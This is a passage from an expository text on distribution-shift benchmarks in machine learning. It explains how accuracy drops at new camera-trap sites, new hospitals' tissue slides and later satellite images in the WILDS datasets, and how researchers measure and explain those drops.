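| Employment, West Virginia to Maryland | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 |
| Employment, people up to 25 to all ages | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 |
| FMoW, ERM | 2.82 | −0.04 | 4.62 |
| FMoW, DANN | 0.25 | 5.29 | 1.49 |

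The figures are percentage points of accuracy lost. In the first example, the researchers had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and differs between the two states. Adding it raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%, so the diagnosis pointed to a useful remedy.

In the age example, retraining on people of all ages raised accuracy only from 66% to 73%, recovering about 7 of the 17 points lost. The researchers had expected young people to be easier to predict because most are still in school. The loss attributed to "unfamiliar inputs" can therefore include loss from inputs that are simply harder to predict, so this method does not replace a test-to-test comparison.

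The FMoW rows help explain why DANN barely reduced the accuracy drop on that dataset. DANN trains a model so that its internal features look alike for training and test images. This reduced the part of the drop that came from unfamiliar features, but the relation between features and labels then differed more between the two datasets. The total drop was 7.4 points with ERM and 7.0 with DANN. The method for splitting the drop works only when training and test inputs overlap and the score averages a loss over examples, so it cannot directly split a drop in macro F1 or worst-group accuracy.

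*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) divides a drop in performance among more specific causes. It estimates how the model would perform if only some parts of the data-generating process had changed, then gives each part its Shapley value, which is its average contribution to the drop over every order in which the changes could occur. Suppose a new stain alone would lower accuracy by 4 points, new patients alone by 2, and both together by 10. The stain adds 4 points to the drop if it changes first and 8 if it changes second, so its share is 6 points and the patients' share is 4.

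This requires a known causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which others. Zhang and colleagues show with a simple linear model that a change in the inputs and a change in the labels can produce the same drop, so one cannot identify the cause from the scores alone. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) does not need a detailed graph and adds confidence intervals, but for images it has to work on a summary of each image instead of the pixels. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* tests whether each proposed cause reproduces the changes in performance across subgroups. A cause that the test does not reject is only potentially important, because the sample may be too small to rule it out.

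The best way to estimate a model's performance after a shift can depend on what caused the shift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested two ways of estimating a model's F1 score on new data, in a task where the model predicts which customers will leave. Reweighting old examples worked well when the customer population had changed, but did worse than assuming no change in performance when a data-processing fault had corrupted the activity records. Altering the recorded activity to match the new data did better than assuming no change when there was a processing fault, but worse when customers' behaviour had changed. Both methods failed when several changes occurred together, which is common in real shifts.

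Pretraining also makes accuracy gaps harder to interpret, because a model may already have seen the "new" domains. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that the domains in standard domain generalization benchmarks are poorly separated. CLIP, which OpenAI pretrained on images and captions, does well on these benchmarks without training on their examples, possibly because its pretraining data included the same domains. A small gap for such a model could mean that it handles the shift well or that the test domains were not new to it.

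## Building a test from camera traps at new locations

A camera trap is a fixed camera that takes photos when heat or motion triggers it. Ecologists use these cameras to monitor wildlife, and one project can produce more photos than its staff have time to sort. Each camera is a convenient domain because researchers know which camera took each photo and can keep some cameras out of the training set. The iWildCam2020-WILDS dataset splits photos this way to test whether a species classifier trained on some cameras works on others.

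### The 2018 study behind the dataset

Beery, Van Horn and Perona were the first to measure this shift, in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), and Beery later joined the WILDS team. They picked 20 cameras at random from one region, the American Southwest, so that the animals and plants would be similar across locations. They used ten cameras for training, one for validation and nine for testing. For comparison, they also tested on photos from the ten training cameras, using those taken on even days for training and those taken on odd days for testing.

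The table gives the percentage of animal photos, or bursts of photos, that the classifier got wrong. A burst is the series of frames, about a second apart, that follows one trigger. In the burst rows, the classifier's most confident answer on any frame is used as the answer for the whole burst.

| Input to the classifier | Training cameras | New cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photo | 19.1 | 41.0 |
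| Whole photos, by burst | 17.7 | 34.5 |
| Cropped animal | 8.1 | 19.6 |
| Cropped animals, by burst | 7.1 | 15.8 |

Errors roughly doubled at new cameras in every row. The overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so it probably does not explain the increase.

One likely cause is the background. A fixed camera photographs the same rocks and bushes thousands of times. If most of the animals at one camera are coyotes, a model can lower its training loss by associating those rocks with coyotes. This association helps on held-out photos from the same camera, so an ordinary test will not expose it. At other locations, it is useless or misleading. *Democratising Camera Trap AI*, a 2026 paper on a model for UK mammals, describes such models as learning "the cameras as much as the animals".

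Background cannot be the only cause of the higher error rate at new cameras. Cropping the images removes most of the background and halved the gap in error rate between familiar and new cameras, from 22 percentage points to 11, but the rate at new cameras was still more than double the rate at familiar ones. Cameras also differ in angle, lighting and distance from the animals, and at night some use infrared and others a white flash.

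Collecting more photos from the same cameras improved accuracy at new cameras only slightly. With images cropped to the animals, training on all the available photos instead of a quarter of them raised accuracy from 80.6% to 83.4%. Beery and colleagues estimated that a model needs about 10,000 training examples of a species to reach the same error rate at new cameras as it reaches with 500 examples at familiar ones.

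### How the WILDS team divided the photos

iWildCam2020-WILDS is much larger, with 203,029 photos from 323 cameras in several countries. The Wildlife Conservation Society supplied the original data. Each photo has one of 182 labels, including "empty", which covers 34% of the photos. The most common animals are the ocellated turkey (8%), the great curassow, another large bird (6%), and the impala (4%). The number of photos per camera ranges from 1 to 8,494, with a median of 194.

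Koh and colleagues made the splits as follows:

1. They assigned cameras at random to three groups: 243 for training, 32 for OOD validation and 48 for the OOD test.
2. They divided the photos from the training cameras by date, again at random, into a training set, an ID validation set and an ID test set.
3. If a camera's photos did not end up in all three of these sets, they moved the photos to the training set.
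4. They removed test photos of any class that was absent from training.

All the photos in a burst went into the same set. Otherwise a model could be trained on one frame and tested on an almost identical one. Such overlaps are easy to miss. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, took 21,640 test photos from a separately collected British archive and found that 1,039 were exact copies of images in his own training archive.

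The last step makes the test easier than field use, where a new camera may photograph a species absent from the training data. The random choice of dates also makes the ID sets easier, because an ID test photo can come from the day after a training photo. The ID score is therefore weak evidence of how the model would do at the same camera in another season. Beery and colleagues had alternated days in their own study because a single cut-off date would have added changes in vegetation and animals to the comparison.

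### Why the score is macro F1

The 2020 competition that supplied the data for WILDS ranked entries by average accuracy. WILDS instead uses macro F1 because rare and endangered species are often the most important to monitor but barely affect average accuracy.

For one class, the F1 score is

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Macro F1 is the plain average of these scores over all the classes in the test set. Suppose an invented test set has 1,000 photos, of which 900 are empty, 90 show impala and 10 show ocelots. A model labels every photo correctly except the ocelots, which it calls empty:

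| Class | Hits | False alarms | Misses | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 900 | 10 | 0 | 0.994 |
| Impala | 90 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ocelot | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Its accuracy is 99%, but its macro F1 is only (0.994 + 1 + 0) / 3, or about 0.66. If the model learned to recognize five of the ten ocelots, accuracy would rise to 99.5% and macro F1 to 0.89.

### The drop at new cameras

For its baseline, the team took a ResNet-50, a standard image network that came already pretrained on ImageNet, and trained it further with ERM on whole photos. The scores are averages over three replicates, and macro F1 is in per cent:

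| Evaluation set | Photos | Macro F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID validation | 7,314 | 48.8 | 82.5 |
| ID test | 8,154 | 47.0 | 75.7 |
| OOD validation | 14,961 | 37.4 | 62.7 |
| OOD test | 42,791 | 31.0 | 71.6 |

Macro F1 fell by 16 points between the two test sets, about a third of its value, while accuracy fell by only 4.1 points. WILDS accepted only datasets with a large drop, so this dataset might not have qualified if it had been scored by average accuracy.

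The small fall in accuracy is not a reliable finding either. Between the two validation sets, the same models lost 19.8 points of accuracy, partly because the cameras in the OOD validation set took fewer empty photos. Accuracy therefore depends heavily on which cameras are randomly selected. Macro F1 fell substantially in both comparisons, by 11.4 and 16.0 points.

A few photos of rare species can have a large effect on macro F1. If a test set contained 100 classes and one of them had a single photo, that photo could move the score by a point. The validation and test sets also contain different classes, because a rare species may appear at a validation camera but at no test camera. Their macro F1 scores are therefore averages over somewhat different lists of species.

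These scores come from a train-to-train comparison, which Koh and colleagues considered sufficient here because they had assigned many cameras at random. They expected a gap of this size to persist in a test-to-test comparison, but noted how much the cameras varied and suggested that later work check it. In the table, the two randomly drawn groups of new cameras differ by 6.4 points of macro F1. That difference is too small to explain a gap of 16 points, but it makes the gap's exact size uncertain.

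Reweighting the training data so that every class counted equally gave rare species more weight, but macro F1 at the new cameras fell to 26.2.

Some of the labels are also wrong. Some ecologists label each frame, while others give a whole burst the same label, so an empty frame taken after an ocelot has left may still be labeled "ocelot". A model that correctly classifies that frame as empty is marked wrong. These errors limit how high any score can be, but Koh and colleagues report that they affect the ID and OOD data equally, so they are unlikely to explain the gap between ID and OOD scores.

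### Tools the baseline leaves out

Ecologists today usually sort photos by first running MegaDetector, a free model that draws boxes around animals, people and vehicles without naming species. They then run a classifier on only the part of the photo inside each box. Leading entries in the 2020 competition did this and also combined the frames of each burst.

The WILDS baseline uses neither MegaDetector nor the bursts. MegaDetector's training photos are not public, so researchers who used it could not control what their system had learned from. Bounding boxes are also expensive to draw, whereas photos with only a species label are plentiful. The WILDS team still accepted leaderboard entries that used MegaDetector, but marked them, and welcomed methods that used the bursts.

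In the 2018 results, cropping and burst information together cut the error rate at new cameras from 41.0% to 15.8%. Detecting animals also carried over to new places better than classifying them. The detectors' mean average precision fell from about 77% at familiar cameras to 71% at new ones, and with burst information it was about 85% at both. *To crop or not to crop* (Ahumada, Beery and colleagues, 2024) found that classifying cropped animals improved macro F1 by around 25% on a much larger collection. The baseline score of 31.0 is therefore useful for comparing training methods under equal conditions, but it is a poor estimate of what a field project can achieve.

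### How current classifiers do at new sites

SpeciesNet, Google's open-source classifier, combines MegaDetector with a model that trained on more than 65 million images and covers nearly 2,500 categories. It can rule out species that do not live in the country where the photo was taken, and it gives a broader label, such as a family, when it is unsure of the species. Birch and Morris (2026), in *Where wild things roam*, report its results on camera-trap projects that Google had held out of training. Fergus (2026), in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, tested it on photos of animals from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi:

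| SpeciesNet result | Google's held-out projects | Kenya, Namibia and Malawi |
|---|---|---|
| Found the animal | 99.4% | 97.7% |
| Gave a species name | 83% | 57% |
| Species name was right | 94.5% | 93.6% |

SpeciesNet's species names were about as reliable in Africa, but it gave them much less often. It labelled the right species in 53% of the African photos, and in only 34% of those from the Malawian woodland. In another 32% of all the photos, its label was correct but broad, such as "bovidae family" for a buffalo. Such broad labels may be enough for a rough count of wildlife, but they would not trigger an alert about a particular species.

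A regional model, DeepFaune-SSA, named the right species in 90.1% of the same photos. It also uses MegaDetector, followed by a classifier fine-tuned on about 52,000 images from sub-Saharan Africa. Regional data alone was evidently not enough, since two other models trained on the same data scored only about 55%. Those models had to find and name animals in a single step, and they scored low largely because they found no animal in about a quarter of the photos. Fergus checked that the test sites were new to DeepFaune-SSA. SpeciesNet's training data included public collections, which may have contained photos from some of these sites. If so, its 53% overstates its accuracy at new locations.

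Part of the advantage of regional models comes from how detailed their labels are. In his British test, Fergus compared a model he had fine-tuned for the UK with SpeciesNet and DeepFaune, a classifier for European wildlife. The UK model was right on 88.8% of photos, SpeciesNet on 59.0% and DeepFaune on 56.5%. But DeepFaune labels both red and grey squirrels "squirrel", which counted as an error. When Fergus accepted labels at DeepFaune's level of detail, DeepFaune scored 91.4%, slightly above the UK model. The detail still matters to conservationists, since British law protects red squirrels and treats grey ones as invasive.

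These results can't be compared with the WILDS scores to measure progress, because the British test covers 14 species and the African one 26, while iWildCam has 182 classes. All but the two single-step models also had a separate animal detector. The results do show that current systems can work well at new sites when the species list is short and regional training data exist.

A model with good average results can still do badly at some cameras. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested BioCLIP 2, a model pretrained on images and text about living things, at 546 cameras. They cropped the images to the animals and told the model which species to expect at each camera, but did not train it on images from those cameras. Accuracy, averaged over species, exceeded 90% at 161 cameras and was between 50% and 80%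 at 162 others. The researchers had no dependable way to predict where the model would do well.

Fine-tuning on labelled photos from a new camera does not always help, because conditions there keep changing. In a closer look at 20 cameras, Jeon and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned the model on all of a camera's past photos and tested it on the next period. Average accuracy fell from 75.8% without fine-tuning to 53.2% with it. Many species had few or no past photos, and both the animals and the background changed between periods. Updating fewer of the model's parameters and correcting for the imbalance between species raised accuracy to 82.2%. This failure cannot show up in iWildCam's ID sets, because they mix dates at random.

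Mistakes on individual photos may matter less for the questions ecologists use the photos to answer. Daniel Thornton of Washington State University and colleagues ran SpeciesNet without human review on photos from Washington, Montana and Guatemala, then used its labels to model where each species lives. Ferguson reports in *AI cuts wildlife tracking time from months to days* that the results agreed with those from expert labels in roughly 85–90% of cases. According to The Applied Ecologist's *Review of camera trap images by artificial intelligence produce accurate models* (2026), the automated models recovered many of the same links between species and landscape features, such as elevation. Such models draw on repeated observations at each site, so one missed animal often makes little difference. Ecologists still need people to check the photos for very rare and easily confused species.

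## Building a test from tissue slides at a new hospital

Pathologists diagnose many cancers by examining thin slices of tissue under a microscope. In breast cancer, they check the sentinel lymph node, which spreading cancer cells are most likely to reach first. The work is slow, and pathologists can miss very small deposits of cancer. Software could help if it also works at hospitals that supplied none of its training slides. Camelyon17-WILDS tests this by training a tumour detector on slides from three hospitals and scoring it on slides from another. The dataset has only one test hospital, compared with 48 new cameras in iWildCam's test, so the score depends heavily on which hospital is used.

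### From 50 slides to 456,000 patches

The slides come from a collection described in *1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients* (Litjens, Bandi and colleagues, 2018). Five medical centres in the Netherlands supplied the collection for two public competitions. WILDS uses 50 slides from the second competition, ten from each centre. These are the slides on which experienced observers outlined every metastasis (a deposit of cancer cells that has spread from the original tumour), and a second person checked the outlines.

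Koh and colleagues turned them into training and test examples in four steps:

1. They reduced each slide to a quarter of its full width and height, which leaves about one micrometre per pixel.
2. They cut out patches of 96 by 96 pixels, moving 32 pixels at a time. Neighbouring patches overlap, but their central squares of 32 by 32 pixels do not.
3. They labelled a patch "tumour" if its central square contained at least one pixel of tumour, and "normal" if the square had no tumour and at least 20% normal tissue. They discarded the rest.
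4. They kept almost all the tumour patches and drew normal ones at random until each hospital had equal numbers of both in each set.

| Set | Hospitals | Slides | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Three | 30 | 302,436 |
| ID validation | The same three | The same 30 | 33,560 |
| OOD validation | A fourth | 10 | 34,904 |
| OOD test | A fifth | 10 | 85,054 |

The team chose the test hospital because its patches looked the most distinctive. It did not make an ID test set because it reasoned that nobody would have labels for only a random selection of a slide's patches. The same objection applies to the ID validation set, whose patches come from the training slides and often share pixels with training patches. A high score on that set is therefore weak evidence that the model would do well on new patients, even at the same three hospitals.

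### How stains and scanners mislead a model

Tissue is almost transparent until a laboratory dyes it, usually with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), which colour cell nuclei blue or purple and most other material pink. The exact shades depend on the dyes, the staining procedure and the thickness of the slice. The scanner then affects the digital image's colour balance, sharpness and compression. Koh and colleagues cite earlier research that found staining to be the main difference between hospitals in similar data. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) notes that, in the Camelyon data, patches from Utrecht are markedly more purple than those from Radboud University Medical Center in Nijmegen.

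Suppose a network learns that tumour tissue in its training slides is a paler purple than the lymph tissue around it. If another hospital's stain is paler overall, normal tissue there may have the shade the network associates with tumour, and the network will mislabel it as tumour. Testing on held-out patches from the training hospitals would not reveal the problem, as with the backgrounds in camera-trap photos.

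A model can also learn to associate a hospital with a diagnosis. BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin, describes a model that confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital it associated with healthy tissue. Camelyon17-WILDS prevents the simplest version of this shortcut by including equal numbers of tumour and normal patches from each hospital. But individual slides are not balanced, so a model could still associate a slide's appearance with a label.

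### The drop in accuracy and the spread between runs

For the baseline, the team trained a DenseNet-121, a standard image network, from scratch with ERM. It repeated the training ten times with the same settings and different random seeds:

| Patches from | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospitals | 93.2 | 5.2 |
| Validation hospital | 84.9 | 3.1 |
| Test hospital | 70.3 | 6.4 |

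Guessing would give 50% accuracy because the classes are balanced. The error rate rose from 6.8% at the training hospitals to 29.7% at the test hospital. The validation hospital's score is slightly inflated because the team stopped each run at the point where accuracy there was highest. When the team chose models by their ID validation accuracy instead, the ID score was 98.7% and the test score was 65.8%, a larger gap.

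The standard deviation of 6.4 points makes it hard to compare methods. If two methods are equally good and a researcher runs each once, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 9 points (6.4 × √2), so one would appear at least 9 points better than the other about a third of the time.

Averaging over more runs reduces the error only slowly. The standard error of the difference between two methods is 5.2 points with three runs of each and 2.9 with ten, so even with ten runs, a difference of less than about 6 points could easily be due to chance. Confirming an improvement of 2 points would take around 80 runs of each method. WILDS asked for ten runs on this dataset, compared with three on most others.

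The spread also matters to a hospital adopting such a model, because it would install a single model, whose accuracy could be far from the average of the ten. Koh and colleagues found that some runs did well at both the training hospitals and the test hospital, but the training and validation data gave no reliable way to identify them. Accuracy varied far more between runs at the test hospital than at the validation hospital.

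### Adding one slide from the test hospital

The 22.9-point gap in accuracy between the training hospitals and the test hospital could partly reflect harder slides at the test hospital. To check this, the team ran a mixed-to-test comparison. They added patches from one randomly chosen test slide to the training set and scored the new models on the other nine test slides. On those nine, the new models averaged 82.9% accuracy, compared with 71.0% for the original models.

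That is a large gain from very little data. The slide held about 6% of the test patches, or roughly 5,000, which is less than 2% of the enlarged training set. The 11.9-point gain has a standard error of about 3.7, so its size is uncertain, but it is unlikely to be due to chance. The result could also depend on which slide was used, since the team tried only one.

The shift probably lowers accuracy by more than 11.9 points, because a single slide cannot cover all the variation at a hospital. Even with the extra slide, the models were about 10 points less accurate than on the ID validation set. Harder test slides and the overlap between the ID validation patches and the training patches could each explain some of that gap.

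### How far the test resembles clinical use

Testing at one hospital cannot show how much accuracy a model would typically lose at a new one. Accuracy was 8.3 points lower at the validation hospital than at the training hospitals, and 22.9 points lower at the test hospital. The team deliberately picked the most distinctive hospital for the test, so the larger drop is closer to a hard case than to an average one. Medical researchers regard testing at an independent hospital as the gold standard, but Koh and colleagues conclude from the difference between the two drops that even this might not be enough.

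All five centres are in one country, and according to Litjens and colleagues, the same model of scanner was used for slides from three of them. Hospitals elsewhere may have different equipment, older or sicker patients, or a different mix of cancer subtypes, so a good score on Camelyon17-WILDS is weak evidence that a detector would work there.

Another limitation is that the test scores patches, while doctors make decisions about patients. A patient's cancer stage depends on how large the metastases are and how many lymph nodes contain them. Entrants in the original Camelyon17 competition had to predict this stage, although for "artificial patients", each of which the organizers had assembled from one centre's slides. The competition did not test for a shift between hospitals, because all five centres supplied both training and test slides.

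Patch accuracy gives large tumours much more weight than small ones. A round metastasis 2 millimetres across would produce more than 3,000 tumour patches in WILDS, while one 0.2 millimetres across would produce a few dozen. A model could miss every small metastasis and lose almost no accuracy, yet those misses could change a patient's stage. A few wrong patches inside a large tumour also lower accuracy, but they would not stop a pathologist from finding the tumour.

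Testing on equal numbers of tumour and normal patches also hides how many false alarms a detector would raise in practice. On such balanced data, 90% of the patches flagged by a hypothetical model that is right on 90% of each class would contain tumour. But if only 100 of 10,000 patches contained tumour, as could happen in a slide with a small metastasis, the model would find 90 of them and also flag 990 normal patches, so only about 8% of its flags would be correct.

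The designers simplified the data in these ways so that more researchers could use it. A single slide can be several gigabytes, tumour is usually much rarer than normal tissue, and the standard scores for whole slides are complicated. With small, balanced patches, a researcher can train an ordinary image network and report plain accuracy. Koh and colleagues describe the result as a controlled testbed for general methods that learn to handle stain variation. They also planned two leaderboards, one of which excluded pretrained models and colour-altering techniques, because stain-specific methods had already closed the gap on a similar dataset.

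These are good reasons for a benchmark that compares training methods. A hospital deciding whether to use a detector would still need to test it on whole slides from its own laboratory, with tumour as rare as it is in practice.

### Hospital signatures in large pathology models

Pathology software now usually starts from a foundation model pretrained on a large collection of unlabelled slides. The model turns each patch of a slide into a list of numbers, called features, and developers train a small classifier on those. Recent studies have found that the features still clearly indicate which hospital a slide came from, even when the model was pretrained on slides from many sources.

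de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten such models on 2,000 patches from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large American archive. The patches covered five cancer types and five centres, with 100 patches for each available combination of the two. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the features to predict either the cancer type or the centre. For Phikon-v2, the classifier got the centre right 99.3% of the time and the cancer type 83.0% of the time. All ten models gave higher accuracy for the centre. Ten patches came from each slide, so unless the researchers kept each slide's patches together when they divided the data, some of this accuracy could come from recognizing individual slides.

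They also found that the signature contributed to mistakes. One of their classifiers gives a patch the most common label among the patches with the most similar features. When it named the wrong cancer, the researchers checked which centres the misleading patches came from. By chance, 20% would have come from the same centre as the misclassified patch. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading patches did.

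PathoROB, a benchmark that BIFOLD developed with the pathology company Aignostics and other partners, extended this work to 20 models, 34 centres and around 100,000 patches. Classifiers identified the hospital from the features with 88–98% accuracy. PathoROB also has a "robustness index", which compares two kinds of neighbour among the patches with the most similar features:

index = A / (A + B)

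A counts neighbours of the same biological class from a different centre, and B counts neighbours of a different class from the same centre. An index near 1 means biology largely determines which patches have similar features, and an index near 0 means the centre does. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877, and those with more training data tended to score higher (correlation 0.69).

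One part of PathoROB uses patches from the same five Dutch centres as WILDS. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, report the index on these patches for ten models, before and after further training that was meant to remove the signature. The table sets six of them beside the classifier accuracies from de Jong and colleagues, which come from the American archive:

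| Model | Centre identified (%) | Cancer type identified (%) | Dutch index, original | Dutch index, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 98.7 | 82.9 | 0.011 | 0.244 |
| Phikon-v2 | 99.3 | 83.0 | 0.019 | 0.702 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 93.4 | 71.1 | 0.382 | 0.872 |
| UNI2-h | 96.0 | 75.4 | 0.544 | 0.901 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 94.8 | 76.7 | 0.703 | 0.933 |
| Virchow2 | 95.7 | 78.6 | 0.799 | 0.935 |

A classifier could identify the centre from any of these models' features, but the index varied widely. Virchow2's features still contain information about the centre, but they depend more on whether a patch contains tumour. With Phikon-v2, B outnumbers A by about 50 to 1.

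The scanner may cause much of the signature in the Dutch data. Filiot and colleagues found that, in the features of Phikon-v2, patches from the three centres that shared a scanner model formed one cluster, while Utrecht and the laboratory LabPON, which used other scanners, each formed their own. If staining were the main difference, the three centres should have separated too. But Utrecht and LabPON also stained their own slides, so this comparison cannot fully distinguish the effect of the scanner from that of staining. A network trained from scratch on WILDS may also respond to different cues.

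### Whether the signature changes predictions

A foundation model can encode which hospital a slide came from without doing harm if the classifier built on it ignores that information. Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology*, tested whether classifiers ignore it, using tissue from 2,875 patients with bowel cancer. For each patient, a laboratory in Norway scanned one slice on five scanners, and a British laboratory had prepared and scanned another slice from the same tumour. Comparing scans of the same slice removes any difference in biology, which comparing slides from different hospitals cannot do.

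The researchers trained classifiers on features from eight foundation models to predict how patients would fare. For six of the models, two images from the same patient that differed in laboratory or scanner received the same prediction 90–93% of the time. The figure was about 86% for Phikon-v2 and 80% for Hibou-L.

Henriksen and colleagues then added two penalties to the classifier's training. One applied when the same piece of tissue had different features on different scanners, and the other when the final predictions differed. Agreement rose above 95% for six of the eight models, and accuracy stayed about the same or improved. In a second task, predicting whether bowel cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, agreement for Virchow2 rose from 83% to 97%. Penalties that were too strong made predictions less accurate, and the best strength varied between models and tasks. The method also requires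 training slides scanned on at least two machines.

Others have changed the foundation models themselves. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) trained seven models to produce matching features for the same spot of tissue across different stains and scanners. It used a public set of tissue samples prepared with 13 staining procedures and scanned on seven scanners. The models' average PathoROB indices rose from a range of 0.470 to 0.861 to a range of 0.836 to 0.909. These scores are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers also used PathoROB to choose which version of each model to keep. Results on most other tasks improved, but several models became worse at estimating how likely their answers were to be correct.

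That paper also notes that Filiot and colleagues, of the company Waiv, had not published their training method as of September 2026. Outsiders could download two of their ten improved models but could not reproduce the training. None of the five Dutch centres contributed to that training, so the higher scores in the table come from centres that were new to the fine-tuning.

A high index does not guarantee stable predictions, and different tests rank the models differently. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* simulated stain changes to test classifiers that detect a genetic feature of tumours. Classifiers built on UNI2-h and H-Optimus-1 were more stable than those built on Virchow2, contrary to earlier reports. One of the three best classifiers for accuracy and stability used an older, less robust foundation model, so training the final classifier can make up for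 some of that weakness.

A few slides with the new stain can also help a foundation model, much as one slide from the test hospital helped the WILDS baseline. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft-tissue tumours, found that several foundation models performed well despite changes in stain and scanner, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied stains.

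## Building tests from satellite images of later years and other countries

Satellites photograph the whole world repeatedly, but people have to label the images by inspecting them or visiting the places they show, so labels cover some countries and years much better than others. Two WILDS datasets test whether a model can work without labels from the place or time where it will be used. In FMoW-WILDS, the model has to recognize land use in images newer than its training data, and in PovertyMap-WILDS, it has to estimate wealth in countries absent from training.

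### Land use in later years

FMoW stands for Functional Map of the World, a collection of more than a million high-resolution images from over 200 countries. Each label is one of 62 types of building or land use, such as a shopping mall or a road bridge. Koh and colleagues divided a subset of the collection by date:

| Set | Period | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 2002–2013 | 76,863 |
| ID validation | 2002–2013 | 11,483 |
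| ID test | 2002–2013 | 11,327 |
| OOD validation | 2013–2016 | 19,915 |
| OOD test | 2016–2018 | 22,108 |

Each period ends at the start of its last year, so images from 2013 belong to the OOD validation set. The sets hold 141,696 images in all. The figure of 523,846 in the WILDS paper's overview table is the size of the source collection in its ordinary colour version.

The source collection often has several images of one site from different dates. WILDS treats each image as a separate example and puts all images of a site in the same group: training, validation or test. But the ID and OOD test sets can share sites, which makes them easier to compare. WILDS also shrinks every image to 224 by 224 pixels, although some originals are thousands of pixels wide.

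The official score is accuracy in the worst of five regions: Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) notes that the WILDS evaluation code leaves out a few images labelled "Other". The OOD test set has only four of these, so if they counted as a region, a model that misclassified all four would score zero.

### The drop in Africa

For the baseline, the team took a DenseNet-121 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further with ERM, using three random seeds. The table combines its accuracies with the image counts that Crasto and Rolf (2025), in *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts*, give for each region:

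| Region | Training images | OOD test images | Accuracy, 2002–2013 (%) | Accuracy, 2016–2018 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 1,582 | 2,593 | 69.1 | 32.3 |
| Americas | 20,973 | 8,024 | 61.4 | 55.7 |
| Asia | 17,809 | 4,963 | 58.9 | 55.4 |
| Europe | 34,816 | 5,858 | 58.4 | 55.6 |
| Oceania | 1,641 | 666 | 69.9 | 59.1 |
| All | 76,863 | 22,108 | 59.7 | 53.0 |

On held-out images from the training years, the model was more accurate in Africa than in Europe, the Americas or Asia, so a developer comparing regions on those images would have had no reason to worry about Africa. On the later images, accuracy fell by 36.8 percentage points in Africa and by 3 to 11 points in the other regions.

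The two shifts therefore compound. In the training years, accuracy was no lower in Africa than elsewhere, and in later years it fell by at most 11 points outside Africa. If the effects were additive, accuracy in Africa would have stayed near 60%.

Chance cannot explain the drop. The later figure for Africa comes from 2,593 images and has a standard error of about 1 point. The earlier figure is less certain. If Africa made up 2% of the ID test set, as it did of the training set, that figure comes from about 230 images and has a standard error of 3 points.

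Overall accuracy barely reflects the problem, because Africa supplies only 12% of the later images. Leaving Africa out would raise overall accuracy in the later years from 53.0% to 55.7%. The official score falls by 26.0 points, from 58.3% to 32.3%. This is less than the drop in Africa, because the 58.3% comes from Europe, the weakest region in the training years.

The decline had already begun in the OOD validation set, which covers 2013 to 2016. Average accuracy was still 59.5%, but accuracy in the worst region had fallen to 48.9%. Someone who checked accuracy by region on those images would have seen part of the problem, but not how much worse it would become.

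The team ran a mixed-to-test comparison to see whether the later images were simply harder. They replaced half of the training images with images from 2013–2018 and kept the total the same. Accuracy in the worst region rose from 32.3% to 48.6%, and average accuracy on the later images rose from 53.0% to 57.4%. Average accuracy on the older images barely changed, from 59.7% to 59.0%, so one model can handle both periods.

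That comparison changed the regional mix of the training images as well as their dates, because Africa's share of the images grows over time, from 2% in the official training set to 4% in the OOD validation set and 12% in the OOD test set. If Africa's share of the added images was between 4% and 12%, the mixed training set contained roughly 2,300 to 5,300 African images, compared with 1,582 in the official one. Some of the 16.3-point gain may come from having more African images, whatever their date. Even with mixed training, the worst region remained 8.8 points below the average.

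### Why Africa and not Oceania

Oceania had almost as few training images as Africa but kept the highest accuracy of any region, so the number of images alone doesn't explain the differences between regions. Koh and colleagues suggest that infrastructure in Oceania looks more like that of regions with plenty of data. If so, having few images from a region may reduce accuracy mainly when the model can't apply what it learned from other regions.

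Africa's images also show a different mix of land uses, with far fewer recreational facilities and many more single homes. A model trained mostly on other regions would tend to predict the wrong mix. But the model did well in Africa on the older images, so this difference cannot be the whole explanation, and the mix within Africa would also have to change over time. The team found no comparably large change between the earlier and later images overall, but Africa makes up so little of the earlier data that a change there could go unnoticed.

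Another suggestion is that Africa changed faster than other regions between 2002 and 2018, but nobody has tested this on FMoW-WILDS. Africa's share of the images also grew sixfold between the training and test sets, so the later images may come from other countries or other kinds of site, which could partly explain the fall in accuracy. Scoring the model only on African sites that appear in both test sets would help to separate the two explanations, if there are enough of these sites.

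New satellite sensors seem less important. WorldView-3 began operating in 2014, but the team saw no sharp change in performance when its images arrived. A new sensor would probably also affect every region rather than mainly one.

The published scores also don't show whether accuracy fell across Africa or only in certain countries. *OT on the Map* (2026) divides FMoW-WILDS by country because conditions vary so much within a continent. But it uses the 25 countries or regions with the most training images, which favours places with good data.

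### Wild-Time

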